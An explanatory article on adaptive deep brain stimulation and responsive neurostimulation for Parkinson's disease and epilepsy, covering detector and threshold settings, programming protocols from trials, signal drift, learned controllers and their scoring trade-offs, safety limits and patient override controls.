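The physician chooses two of the four available recording channels and can apply two detectors to each. *A Rational Approach to Understanding and Evaluating Responsive Neurostimulation* describes a clinic that left stimulation off for about a month after surgery so the team could compare the detections with patients' seizure diaries.

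The device usually makes 600 to 2,000 detections a day, according to *Cortical stimulation in pharmacoresistant focal epilepsies*. Hardly anyone has that many seizures. Physicians tune the detectors to the earliest electrical sign of a seizure, and at that stage a seizure looks much like the brief discharges that occur in an epileptic brain without developing further. A stricter detector would ignore more of these discharges, but it would also miss some seizures or respond only after they had developed.

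The visible drawbacks of a false detection are small. A burst typically lasts a tenth or a fifth of a second, and a day's stimulation totals about six minutes. Each burst uses some battery, and the device cannot record during it. It is much harder to tell whether an unnecessary burst harms the patient, because a trial comparing stimulation with no stimulation cannot isolate the effect of individual bursts.

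Some of these bursts may even help. Seizures tend to become less frequent over years of treatment, so some researchers think that RNS gradually changes the networks that produce them, as well as interrupting individual seizures. In that case, stimulating a harmless discharge could be part of the treatment. If the theory is wrong, the patient is receiving hundreds of pointless bursts a day. How sensitive a detector should be depends partly on whether the theory is right, but physicians have to choose a setting without knowing. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding* describes the search for good settings as largely manual work that can take months or years.

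The daily count of detections is also a poor measure of the patient's epilepsy. *Expert and deep learning model identification of iEEG seizures* notes that a recording does not always contain a seizure, even when the device detects a long stretch of abnormal activity. A physician can halve the count by making the detector less sensitive, without preventing any seizures.

### How to spot a failing proxy

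The clearest warning that a brain signal may not represent the goal is a patient who reports getting worse while the signal improves or holds steady. The patient's report should then count for more than the signal, because the signal is useful only if it predicts how the patient is doing.

A clinician can check for this directly with the Percept, which stores ten-minute averages of the signal for up to 60 days and lets the patient trigger a 30-second recording during a bad spell. If beta was high in the bad hours and stimulation had already reached its upper limit, the signal was tracking the symptoms and the settings need attention. If beta was low, the device was probably holding stimulation down when the patient needed it.

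The same mismatch week after week is strong evidence against the signal, though one bad afternoon is not. The 30-second recording covers frequencies up to 100 cycles per second, so it may show that the peak has shifted or that the signal has become noisy. A different band or pair of contacts might fix either problem. If the peak is clean and hasn't moved, the complaint may be about something beta never tracked, such as tremor or low mood.

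## Setting the thresholds and limits

Once a clinician has picked a signal, someone must still set the thresholds, stimulation limits and time delays. These settings turn an aim such as "less stiffness without slurred speech" into instructions a device can follow. There is no agreed way to choose them, and Koeglsperger and colleagues list the best thresholds and reaction times among the field's open questions.

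### The two control rules

The Percept offers two rules. In the version below, T is a threshold and "signal" is the power in the chosen frequency band.

```
SINGLE THRESHOLD
if signal > T:       move stimulation to the upper limit
if signal < T:       move stimulation to the lower limit
default ramp:        250 milliseconds in either direction

DUAL THRESHOLD
if signal > T_high:  raise stimulation, stopping at the upper limit
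if signal < T_low:   lower stimulation, stopping at the lower limit
otherwise:           hold stimulation where it is
default ramp:        2.5 minutes up, 5 minutes down
```

The single-threshold rule switches stimulation quickly between two strengths. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version that ran on laboratory equipment soon after surgery. The researchers set the threshold by rule of thumb, and when beta crossed it, stimulation rose over 250 milliseconds to a voltage they already knew to be effective. The Percept uses the same ramp. It targets long bursts of beta, lasting more than half a second, which researchers associate with worse symptoms. To avoid reacting to brief changes, the device waits until the signal has stayed across the threshold for an "onset duration", which ADAPT-PD clinicians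 could set between 200 and 500 milliseconds.

The dual-threshold rule works over minutes and is meant to follow levodopa as it takes effect and wears off. Between the thresholds, the same reading can go with weak stimulation if the signal has just risen from below the band, or with strong stimulation if it has just fallen from above. The factory settings lean towards too much stimulation, because the current rises twice as fast as it falls. A signal that spent equal time above and below the band would gradually push the current towards the upper limit.

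Stanslaski and colleagues suggest a dual threshold for patients who swing between good and bad hours, and a single threshold for those who do well on continuous DBS but get side effects, such as poor speech, at the strength needed for full symptom control.

### Programming in ADAPT-PD, step by step

The ADAPT-PD clinicians worked through a fixed sequence, usually over two days.

1. **Upper limit, off medication.** The clinician finds the highest safe current that controls the symptoms with the fewest side effects. This is a clinical judgement, informed by what the patient reports feeling.
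2. **Lower limit, on medication.** The clinician finds the smallest current that still controls the symptoms.
3. **First signal reading, off medication.** For dual threshold, the clinician sets the current to the lower limit and averages the signal over 30 seconds. That average becomes the upper threshold. For single threshold, the clinician takes the reading with no stimulation at all.
4. **Second signal reading, off medication.** The clinician repeats the measurement at the upper limit. For dual threshold, the result becomes the lower threshold. For single threshold, the default lies 75% of the way from the first reading to the second. The clinician takes the measurements in steps 3 and 4, but the trial's formula determines the starting thresholds.
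5. **Ramp times.** Medtronic supplies the defaults. The clinician tests them for five minutes and, in dual-threshold mode, can choose anything from one to ten minutes in each direction.
6. **Check once the medication is working.** The clinician examines the patient again and adjusts the lower limit if symptoms break through. In single-threshold mode, the clinician also moves the threshold until the patient gets enough stimulation without tingling.
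7. **Up to two months of adjustment.** The patient lives with each mode at home while the clinician refines the settings. Both then help to judge whether the mode is acceptable compared with continuous DBS.

Patients have a formal say at the last step. Under the trial's scoring grid, as the FDA reproduces it, a mode could pass if symptom control was "unchanged", but failed if it was worse or if side effects significantly interfered with the patient's functioning. *Programming Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in the Clinic* (Herrington, Beudel and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least one mode passed in 60 of 68 patients and both passed in 43. More patients tolerated dual threshold (55) than the other mode (48).

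The first settings often needed correcting. During setup and adjustment, 39 of 70 participants had at least one stimulation-related adverse event, but the FDA explains that the trial counted any complaint that led to reprogramming. In the evaluation phase that followed, 17 of 60 participants had such an event.

Clinicians individualised the limits and thresholds, but left the upward ramp at its default on 65% of the electrodes in single-threshold mode and 72% in dual-threshold mode. The defaults may have been good, or clinicians may have had no strong reason to change them, since no bedside test shows whether three minutes would be better than two and a half. Either way, the manufacturer's engineers effectively chose how quickly stimulation increased for most of these patients.

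### Why stimulation no longer falls to zero

In earlier studies of both rules, the current could drop to zero when beta was low. According to Stanslaski and colleagues, patients in at least one of these studies sometimes received too little stimulation and their symptoms returned. ADAPT-PD therefore set a minimum current for each patient at which treatment still worked acceptably.

The minimum stimulation level is a sensible precaution against an imperfect signal, because a misleading reading can then reduce the patient's stimulation but not stop it.

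The floor also greatly limits how much adaptive DBS can adapt. Although the FDA's table of settings allows limits from 0 to 25.5 milliamps (mA), the average gap between the two limits in ADAPT-PD was 0.8 mA in single-threshold mode and 0.9 mA in dual-threshold mode. Herrington and colleagues put that gap at about a third of the average current. Most of the stimulation was always on, so a clinician who chose the limits well had already determined most of the treatment before the algorithm made any adjustments.

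Other choices came from hardware limits. Each time the current changes, the device has to ignore its own recording briefly, which engineers call blanking. In single-threshold mode, this lasts 550 milliseconds by default. If the device adjusted each side of the brain separately, a change on one side could blank the recording from the other and leave that side under-stimulated. So in this mode, when the signal on either side crosses the threshold, the device changes the current on both. A patient with a stiff right arm may therefore get extra current on both sides, even if the left arm is fine.

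Single-threshold mode also uses more power, because it has to sample the signal 20 times a second, compared with 5 for dual threshold. According to the FDA, the median ADAPT-PD patient loses 4% a year in battery longevity with single threshold and gains 5% with dual threshold, compared with continuous DBS. Medtronic tells clinicians in its labelling not to use adaptive mode in anyone with two implanted stimulators, because one could pick up the other's pulses and respond to them as if they were brain activity.

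### A worked example

The patient below and all his numbers are invented, and the signal is in arbitrary units.

Off medication, his stiffness eases at 3.0 mA, and anything stronger slurs his speech. His neurologist makes 3.0 mA the upper limit. On medication he does well with as little as 2.0 mA, which becomes the lower limit. The neurologist then measures his signal off medication. It averages 100 with no stimulation and 40 at 3.0 mA, so the ADAPT-PD default gives:

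T = 100 − 0.75 × (100 − 40) = 55

Koeglsperger and colleagues describe a different typical setting, at the baseline plus 50% of the signal's range. They take the range from the signal's own rise and fall, so the two methods need not start from the same endpoints. If the neurologist uses 40 and 100 for both, the second method gives:

T = 40 + 0.50 × (100 − 40) = 70

The man takes levodopa at 8:00 and again at noon. The table shows the signal the device would record in each half hour at 2.0 mA. For simplicity, the example assumes that the signal is steady within each half hour and that 3.0 mA always brings it down to 40 or less.

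| Half hour starting | Signal at 2.0 mA | Current with T = 55 | Current with T = 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8:00 (takes pill) | 76 | Switches between 2.0 and 3.0 mA | Switches between 2.0 and 3.0 mA |
| 8:30 | 66 | Switches between 2.0 and 3.0 mA | 2.0 mA |
| 9:00 | 58 | Switches between 2.0 and 3.0 mA | 2.0 mA |
| 9:30 | 48 | 2.0 mA | 2.0 mA |
| 10:00 | 44 | 2.0 mA | 2.0 mA |
| 10:30 | 50 | 2.0 mA | 2.0 mA |
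| 11:00 | 60 | Switches between 2.0 and 3.0 mA | 2.0 mA |
| 11:30 | 74 | Switches between 2.0 and 3.0 mA | Switches between 2.0 and 3.0 mA |

The switching happens because stimulation changes the signal. At 8:00 the reading of 76 is above the threshold, so the current jumps to 3.0 mA. That pushes the reading below the threshold, and the current drops back to 2.0 mA. The signal then rises above the threshold again, and the cycle repeats. By 10:00 the drug is keeping the signal below the threshold without the higher current, so the current stays at the lower limit.

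The man gets bursts of extra stimulation for two and a half of the four hours with the threshold at 55, and for one hour with it at 70. His limits, symptoms and pills are the same in both columns. If his main complaint is stiffness while he waits for a pill to work, 55 probably suits him better. If he develops dyskinesia at around 9:00, when the drug and the stimulation overlap, he may be better off with 70. The choice can't be reduced to a formula, because it depends on whether the stiffness or the dyskinesia bothers him more.

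Dual-threshold control would change his stimulation that morning. The review's typical settings put the upper threshold 20% of the range below the peak and the lower threshold the same amount above the baseline. With a peak of 76 and a baseline of 44, the thresholds are about 70 and 50. At 8:00 the signal is above 70, so the current starts to climb. If the signal falls evenly as the current rises, it is back at 70 roughly 25 seconds later, when the current reaches about 2.2 mA, and the current holds there. At 9:30 the signal drops below 50 and the current returns to 2.0 mA.

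His current never gets near the 3.0 mA that relieved his stiffness in the clinic. A real signal fluctuates from second to second, so his current would vary more than this. But the rule adjusts the current only to bring the reading back inside the band, and a patient can still be stiff when the reading is there.

### Eight patients on the commercial system

In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) tried dual-threshold mode in eight patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. All eight already had Percept implants and stable settings for continuous stimulation, and the team did not select them for particular symptoms or a strong beta signal.

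All the patients had continuous DBS first, and everyone knew which treatment was running. The patients reported their symptoms in a phone app, which prompted them six times a day, at unpredictable moments, for about two weeks on each treatment. On a nine-point scale, average well-being rose from 5.92 to 6.73 with adaptive stimulation (p = 0.007). General movement rose from 5.47 to 6.20, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Tremor and dyskinesia hardly changed on average.

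The averages cover seven patients because an eighth stopped before the programming was finished. He had only minor trouble with fine hand movements and found the extra visits too burdensome. Well-being rose in all seven, significantly in three. Dyskinesia became significantly worse in two and better in one.

Six of the eight were still using adaptive DBS more than four months later. The seventh went back to continuous DBS even though his scores for well-being and movement had improved. He had come in with walking problems and still had spells of festination, in which steps become short and hurried. His average score was a poor guide to whether the treatment had done what he wanted.

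The well-being result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the algorithm. As in ADAPT-PD, enthusiasm for the new treatment may have raised the ratings. Patients answered only about half of the prompts during the adaptive phase, and the study had no objective measure of symptoms. In 7 of the 16 brain hemispheres, the team had to change the continuous settings beforehand because the old ones did not allow sensing. Patients were therefore comparing adaptive DBS with a continuous treatment partly adjusted to suit the sensor. They then had an average of 7.8 visits each to program the adaptive settings, and one patient's pulse frequency went up from 85 to 125 per second, which improved tremor control. Some of the benefit may have come from this clinical attention and reprogramming.

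#### Finding thresholds that work

The Berlin team took its starting thresholds from Medtronic's guidance, which differs from the ADAPT-PD method. They recorded beta at home for about two weeks on continuous DBS, then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime readings. A quarter of those readings therefore lay above the upper threshold, whether the patient was stiff for most of the day or hardly ever. Percentiles ensure that the controller has something to respond to, but a clinician can't tell from them how much beta is too much for a particular patient. Busch and colleagues treat these thresholds as a first approximation, to be adjusted according to how the patient fares.

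The settings then needed many corrections. At the first follow-up visit, stimulation was stuck at one of its limits on 6 of the 16 sides. In one man, the current on the right stayed at the upper limit for most of the day until the team raised the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500 in the device's units. Another patient had no home recordings, so the team set his thresholds from a short session in the clinic. Those thresholds were too high, so his stimulation stayed at the lower limit and he had "off" symptoms.

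In four of the eight patients, testing on medication had also produced a lower limit that was too weak. For such patients, the team recommends checking the lower limit off medication as well. In the man with the walking problems, stimulation on his left side was adapting smoothly between 2.2 and 2.7 mA, but his tremor returned at the bottom of that range before each pill. The signal and thresholds seemed to be working as intended, so the team raised the lower limit to 2.4 mA.

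Simulations offer a more systematic way to find a starting point. In their study of step-timed stimulation, Louie and colleagues ran them on each patient's own recordings, and the final thresholds were all within 10% of the predictions. They could tell at once whether a threshold was right because they were detecting leg swings, which are visible. A neurologist adjusting thresholds to levodopa cycles may have to wait days to find out.

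#### When movement drives the current up

The most worrying fault involved dyskinesia. Four of the eight patients had dyskinetic periods during the adjustment phase even though stimulation appeared to be adapting properly. Busch and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in such cases. Involuntary movements contaminate the recording with a signal that looks like high beta, so the device raises the current when the patient needs less, which makes the movements worse.

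The team confirmed the first part of that chain in one woman. When she walked, the measured power rose, mainly because of movement artefacts, and the current rose with it. They made three changes:

- They took the control signal only from the right side of her brain, where the recording was cleaner.
- They lowered the upper limit, so that a false reading could do less harm.
- They lengthened the onset duration to 3.6 seconds, so that brief artefacts would no longer trigger a change.

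Each fix has a drawback. The left side of her brain no longer influences its own treatment, she has less current in reserve for bad hours, and the device reacts later to real changes. A delay of a few seconds matters little for a rule that works over minutes, but it would defeat the purpose of single-threshold mode, because the bursts that mode is meant to catch would already be over.

The team considered a setup satisfactory if stimulation followed beta without remaining fixed at either limit and the patient had no severe symptoms from too much or too little current. The first condition concerns the device's behavior, so a setup that kept the current at its lower limit all day would have failed it even if the patient felt perfectly well.

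### Drift and re-tuning

A threshold that fits at first may not fit months later. In the Berlin study, beta rose or fell over several days on 3 of the 16 sides, and the team had to keep adjusting the thresholds. In the study by Scafa and colleagues, the participant who had earlier used beta-controlled DBS needed six clinic sessions in three months, five of them to set up and refine the controller.

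*Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* explains that neither the Percept nor Newronika's AlphaDBS can move its own thresholds. If the signal drifts far enough and nobody intervenes, it stays on one side of the thresholds and the current stays at one limit. The patient then has continuous DBS again, at a strength nobody would have chosen as a fixed setting. Symptoms may return if the current stays at the lower limit, while constant overstimulation may cause side effects if it stays at the upper one.

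Even a small drift in the readings can reduce or end the invented patient's extra stimulation. Suppose all his readings fall by a fifth while his symptoms stay the same. His 8:00 reading drops from 76 to 61 and his 8:30 reading from 66 to 53. His extra stimulation then shrinks from two and a half hours to one if the threshold is 55, and he gets none if it is 70. He would notice only that the treatment no longer works as well.

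Long-term evidence is limited. In *Full-year Open-label Tracking of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease*, Yao, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) followed two men at UCSF for a year after a blinded trial had validated their settings. One needed 5 adjustments and the other 17. On average, about a third of the adjustments involved a change of medication or of the brain signal used to control stimulation, and the rest changed the strength of stimulation. The signal drifted in three of the men's four brain hemispheres, which altered how much stimulation they received. Both men's quality of life stayed steady, though one man's symptom relief declined slightly.

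By contrast, Parkinson's News Today's *Adaptive DBS consistently eased Parkinson’s symptoms in man, 61* reports on a patient with gamma-controlled stimulation whose doctors found that the original settings stayed appropriate "for long periods" without changes to the algorithm. There are too few patients to know which experience is typical. An ordinary clinic might manage five adjustments a year, but seventeen would be hard to sustain, particularly for patients who live far from a specialist.

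Re-tuning also risks cancelling the device's response to worsening disease. When beta climbs over several months, the recording may have changed, or the patient's Parkinson's may have become worse. If the recording has changed, the clinician should raise the thresholds to match, but if the disease has worsened, the higher reading is a reason for more treatment. Recalculating the percentiles at each visit raises the thresholds in both cases. The recording alone can't distinguish between them, so the clinician needs to examine the patient and ask how the past weeks have been before moving a threshold.

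## Letting an algorithm learn the settings

Software could take over some of this re-tuning. A learning algorithm would try different settings, or analyze records of a patient's past settings, and keep the ones that worked best. Somebody must first write the scoring rule it uses to rank the results. That rule fixes how stiffness is weighed against slurred speech, whereas a neurologist who sets thresholds by hand can reconsider the balance at each visit.

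A typical score looks like this:

```
score = −(symptom signal + w_E × energy + w_S × side effects)
```

The algorithm searches for the highest score, and because of the minus sign, each of the three items lowers a setting's score. The weights, w_E and w_S, determine how much symptom relief the algorithm will give up to save energy or avoid side effects. Experiments can't determine the correct weights, because the weights reflect somebody's judgment about what is worth having.

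### Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, the part of the system that reads the brain signal and adjusts the stimulation from moment to moment. Each adjustment receives a score based on what happens next. Over many rounds, the algorithm alters the controller to raise the total score, usually counting later points slightly less than immediate ones. The resulting rule can be far more complicated than a threshold and much harder for a clinician to understand.

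Bayesian optimisation usually searches for one good setting, such as a frequency. After each test, the algorithm estimates the score at every possible setting and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tests a setting whose estimate is promising or very uncertain.

A stimulator can respond to brain activity quickly while learning its settings more slowly. Grado, Johnson and Netoff (2018), in *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation*, used a computer model of Parkinson's disease in which a fast inner loop responded to the beta rhythm and a slower outer loop adjusted the inner loop's settings by Bayesian optimisation. The outer loop had to divide its time between using the best settings found so far and trying others that might be better. Trying bad settings is harmless in a computer model, but a patient would have to live through them.

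### How a weight can change the treatment

The patient below is invented. She has tried three currents, each marked out of 10 for stiffness, energy use and side effects. Lower marks are better. Energy use rises with the square of the current. She likes 2.6 mA best, because it relieves most of her stiffness and hardly affects her speech. The score the algorithm would select is in bold.

| Current | Stiffness | Energy | Side effects | Score: w_E = 0.2, w_S = 1 | Score: w_E = 1, w_S = 1 | Score: w_E = 0.2, w_S = 0 |
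| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 mA | 6 | 4 | 0 | −6.8 | **−10** | −6.8 |
| 2.6 mA | 3 | 7 | 1 | **−5.4** | −11 | −4.4 |
| 3.2 mA | 2 | 10 | 4 | −8.0 | −16 | **−4.0** |

The patient's body and wishes are the same in all three columns. With an energy weight of 0.2, the algorithm selects the current she likes, but with a weight of 1 it selects 2.0 mA, which leaves her stiff. Its choice changes at a weight of two-thirds, where the two currents score the same. In the last column, the engineers have left out side effects, perhaps because they had no way to measure them, and the algorithm selects the current that slurs her speech.

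The scale of each score matters as much as its weight. If the engineers had scored energy out of 100 instead of 10, the same weight of 0.2 would have made energy count ten times as much.

### Who gains from saved energy

There are good reasons to include energy. When a non-rechargeable battery runs down, a surgeon has to replace the stimulator, and Koeglsperger and colleagues describe these replacements as the main source of DBS-related infections. Patients with rechargeable stimulators have less to gain, mainly shorter charging times. Insurers and public health systems would pay for fewer operations. A manufacturer could advertise a longer-lasting device or fit a smaller battery, though it would also sell fewer replacements. The size of these benefits is still unknown because the field lacks formal cost-effectiveness analyses.

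An energy term can also leave out some of the energy a device uses. In ADAPT-PD, single-threshold mode delivered 13% less stimulation energy than continuous DBS, yet it shortened battery life. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that sensing alone can increase power use by up to about 15%. If the score counts only stimulation energy, an algorithm could therefore sacrifice some of a patient's symptom relief without sparing her an operation to replace the battery.

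### The Duke controllers

A group at Duke University has tested learned controllers in people. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, worked with four patients who had a Medtronic research stimulator. Every two seconds, a tablet computer used the last 20 seconds of beta readings to choose a new strength, anywhere from zero to the patient's usual continuous level. For each two-second step, the score was:

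```
if beta is below the threshold:        score = −0.3 × a
if beta is at or above the threshold:  score = −1 − 0.3 × a

a = strength as a fraction of the usual level
```

With these numbers, lowering the average strength by a tenth of the usual level counted as much as preventing three high beta readings in every hundred. The team used the same numbers for all four patients, although their symptoms differed.

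The score had no term for side effects, though the penalty on strong stimulation may have partly served as one. It also had no term for tremor, which beta does not track. In two of the four patients, tremor returned within seconds when stimulation was weak. A controller could therefore have raised its score by lowering the current while a patient had tremor.

The researchers measured what mattered to patients, but only at the end of each session. Patients opened and closed a hand for ten seconds, a watch recorded their tremor, and they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. The researchers used these results to judge the finished controllers, but left them out of the training score because each session produced only one set, compared with hundreds of two-second steps.

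The algorithm learned "offline", training on stored recordings between monthly visits. The team then used a statistical model of each patient to predict which new controllers would do best, and tried two to four of them at the next visit. An earlier version of the prediction method, from 2022, had been limited to a computer model of the brain.

The learned controllers used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous DBS. Most comparisons of beta, hand speed, tremor and satisfaction showed no statistically significant difference. The team concluded that the treatments worked about equally well, but the trial was too small and short to support that conclusion. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes, and each patient spent only about 3 to 4.5 hours in total on learned controllers. The trial could easily have missed a real loss of benefit, and it could not detect problems that take days to appear.

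A companion paper tested whether the training score predicted how patients fared. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, compared six controllers in each of four patients. Their measure of the human outcome was half satisfaction rating, a quarter hand speed and a quarter tremor. The training score, which again penalised high beta and strong stimulation, had only a weak to moderate correlation with that outcome. In two patients the rank correlation was 0.09, so a controller's place in the ranking by training score gave almost no clue to its place in the ranking by human outcome. (The paper reports negative linear correlations and does not explain the sign convincingly, so only their modest size is safe to use.)

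There were only six controllers per patient, and clinicians had already screened out those that looked risky or ineffective. Removing the worst controllers makes any correlation look weaker. Still, a clinic would also have to choose among acceptable controllers, and the training score was a poor guide to that choice.

Other teams have automated different parts of the job. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (Johnson, Dosenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof-of-principle system from Simon Little's laboratory at UCSF. The system automatically chose everything from the brain signal to the final settings while patients stayed at home, and it reduced dyskinesia and sped up typing. Fleeting and colleagues report that another UCSF team devised a Walking Performance Index and used the statistical model behind Bayesian optimisation to find each patient's best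 settings for walking. Because the index measures walking, patients whose main complaint is speech would need a different one.

### Newer controllers, mostly in simulated brains

Despite its title, *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Carter, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports work done entirely in simulation. The team based 68% of the algorithm's score on a brain signal linked to Parkinson's and 32% on power use. Within the power portion, frequency counted for 85% and amplitude for 15%. They chose that split by trial and error to discourage high frequencies, which can cause a weak voice, nausea and trouble with eye movements.

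The trained controller used 31% less power than continuous stimulation and suppressed the signal slightly more. It saved power by lowering the amplitude, but its average frequency was 135 pulses per second, slightly above the 130 used in continuous stimulation. The weight the team had chosen to protect patients from side effects did not bring the frequency below that level. The simulation did not measure side effects, so it can't show whether this matters.

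Other teams have written different scores for the same disease. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025), also a simulation study, penalises large excesses of beta disproportionately and discourages unnecessary pulses. *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) combines beta and energy with a third term for unbroken pauses in stimulation, because longer pauses are generally considered safer. All these choices may be reasonable, but a patient moved from one controller to another would get a treatment with a different aim.

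A good score doesn't guarantee a good controller either. Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, trained three kinds of neural network on one score in a simulated rat brain. A network lost points when beta was above a threshold. When beta was below it, the network gained points, and gained more for using less current. In a test that alternated between healthy and parkinsonian periods, the results were:

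- The team's own network delivered 80% less electrical charge than continuous DBS and kept beta low.
- A simpler network turned the current down to its minimum. It saved 94.8% of the charge and did nothing for beta.
- The third network left every setting at its maximum and used 50.6% more energy than continuous DBS.

This comparison was a single run, so it provides little evidence about which kind of network is best. But the first network found a much better solution to the same problem, so the other two failures came from the learning rather than the score. Someone therefore has to test the trained controller as well as check the score used to train it.

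The successful network stopped stimulating when the researchers cut off its input, which they took as evidence that it was responding to the brain and had not merely memorised a pattern. The same behaviour is worrying, though, because a faulty sensor would switch off a patient's treatment unless the clinician had set a minimum current like the one in ADAPT-PD.

The energy saving is doubtful too. Nguyen and colleagues ran a compressed version of the network on a low-power chip, which drew 0.52 milliwatts. By the paper's formula and its typical settings for a human patient, continuous stimulation through one lead draws about 0.32 milliwatts. An implant that ran the chip constantly would use more power than the algorithm saved. An implant with two leads would roughly break even.

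Learned stimulation for epilepsy has had less testing in people. The Duke paper on offline learning cites three reinforcement-learning proposals from 2008 to 2017, which it describes as evaluated only in simulations. Learning would also be slow if the score counted seizures directly, because someone with two seizures a month would give the algorithm very little data.

### Learning from what patients choose

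The obvious alternative to a brain signal is the patient's opinion. In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) compared patients' opinions with a physical measurement in two people who had stopped their medication overnight. A motorised handle turned the forearm and measured its stiffness at different stimulation frequencies. Bayesian optimisation, scoring only stiffness, picked the highest frequency each person could tolerate, which was 155 pulses per second for one and 185 for the other.

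The team also repeatedly asked each person whether the current frequency was better or worse than the previous one. The answers favoured 70 to 110 pulses per second, roughly the lowest range at which stiffness was already close to its minimum. Optimizing the score could push the frequency higher, because the score counted even tiny further reductions in stiffness and ignored side effects. Results from two people cannot show how common this gap between score and preference is, but it is the error in the last column of the invented example.

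To learn from choices, the algorithm assumes that each setting has a hidden value to the patient, written f, and that the patient judges it with some random error of size σ. The chance that she prefers setting A to setting B is then:

```
P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 × σ) )
```

Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the two settings are equally good, the chance that she chooses A is 50%. If A is better by one unit and σ is 1, the chance is about 76%. The algorithm uses a series of choices to estimate the values most likely to have produced them. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) presents a general method that also decides which pair to compare next, so that people answer far fewer questions.

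Nobody has to set a weight for side effects with this approach, because the patient has already taken them into account. She can't feel the battery draining, though. If battery life matters to her, someone has to tell her how much power each setting uses.

Researchers disagree about whether patients should compare settings or rate them. Louie and colleagues argue that people find numerical ratings difficult and are more accurate when they compare settings. Koeglsperger and colleagues are more positive about visual analogue scales, where patients mark a point on a line between two extremes. The studies they cite include VISUAL-STIM, a 2020 trial that aimed to establish such a scale for DBS programming, and later work on how reliable patients' marks are. One practical advantage of ratings is that the patient doesn't need to remember how the previous setting felt.

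Both methods work best when stimulation acts quickly. Stiffness can change soon after a new setting, but psychiatric DBS programming involves weeks between changes and relies on noisy self-reports, according to *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023). At two weeks per setting, even eight tests would take almost four months. In that time, a bereavement or a new drug might change the patient's mood more than any of the settings did.

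Nagrale and colleagues want a faster, objective measure, and tested their approach on simulated data. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, an algorithm adjusted stimulation according to rats' reaction times and settled on a non-zero strength in all six animals. Using reaction times solves the problem of speed but again relies on a proxy, since someone can react faster and still be depressed.

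Mood affects ratings in the short term as well. A patient who slept badly may mark down a setting she liked the day before. Comparing two settings within the same hour reduces this problem, but only for effects that appear within the hour.

Stimulation that changes the judgement itself is harder to deal with. A doctor refused the higher voltage that the man with obsessive-compulsive disorder wanted, but an algorithm that maximised his ratings would have raised it as long as the ratings kept rising. Waiting a day before counting his answer would slow the learning and might not help, since he was still asking for more the day after the test. For treatments that act on mood, the score should probably never consist of the patient's ratings alone.

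### Which settings an algorithm may try

An algorithm can't learn anything new if it tries only settings known to be good, so somebody has to decide how bad a setting the patient may experience. At Duke, neurologists and neurosurgeons set the safe range. Early in training, the controller picked strengths at random between a lower bound and the patient's usual level, so patients could get too little stimulation but never more than usual. Clinical experts supervised the sessions, under conditions approved by the FDA and the university's ethics board. In the study of stiffness, a clinician changed each frequency by hand and watched for side effects.

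Separate limits on each setting may not be enough. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) point out that tolerability usually depends on electrical charge, the current multiplied by the pulse length. A current that is safe with short pulses may be too strong with long ones. They warn that slightly too much current in the wrong place can trigger a seizure, and that sensitivity differs between patients.

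Their simulations also showed that standard Bayesian optimisation often failed to find the best settings when Cohen's d was below 0.3. Cohen's d measures the size of an effect as the average change divided by the random spread of the measurements. The algorithm failed because uncertainty was greatest at the edges of the permitted range, so it kept testing settings there. Most of the published effects that the two researchers reviewed were below 0.5, and in one DBS study of reaction times it was 0.185.

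For a patient, one of those edges is the strongest stimulation the clinician allows. The people whose responses are hardest to measure could therefore spend the most time there, even though those tests would provide the least useful information. A modified search that avoided the edges worked well even at a d of 0.1. But each simulated search ran for 1,200 tests, and the algorithm was given the exact safety boundary. A patient might manage 1,200 reaction-time trials, but not 1,200 judgements about her mood, and her clinician can only estimate the boundary.

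Carter and colleagues hope that controllers will eventually keep learning in live patients, with "no additional tuning from a neurologist". Someone would still have to set the limits and revise them as the disease progressed. The safest arrangement would keep those limits outside the algorithm's control and let it change settings only in small steps. The patient should also know when the device is testing a setting. This is obvious in the clinic, but at home she might mistake the effects of a poor setting for a bad day and take an extra pill.

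The limits should cover how long a setting is used as well as its current. A setting that is harmless for ten minutes in front of a neurologist may be intolerable for a week, particularly if it makes someone listless or impulsive in ways a sensor wouldn't detect.

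## Giving the patient a way to overrule the device

A patient who finds a setting intolerable at home needs a way to change it before the next appointment. In principle, an implant could offer six controls. The patient could switch stimulation off, go back from adaptive to continuous stimulation, choose between programs the clinician has prepared, adjust the strength within limits, or change those limits. With the sixth control, the patient could mark an event, such as a fall, which wouldn't change the stimulation at the time but would help the clinician find the relevant part of the recordings.

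### What patients can do today

People with a Percept control it through an app on a handset, which reaches the implant through a separate communicator. Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* describes a button that turns stimulation off. The handbook warns patients to talk to their clinician before using it, because symptoms may return and for some people that can be a medical emergency. Pausing adaptive mode is much gentler because stimulation continues at a fixed level.

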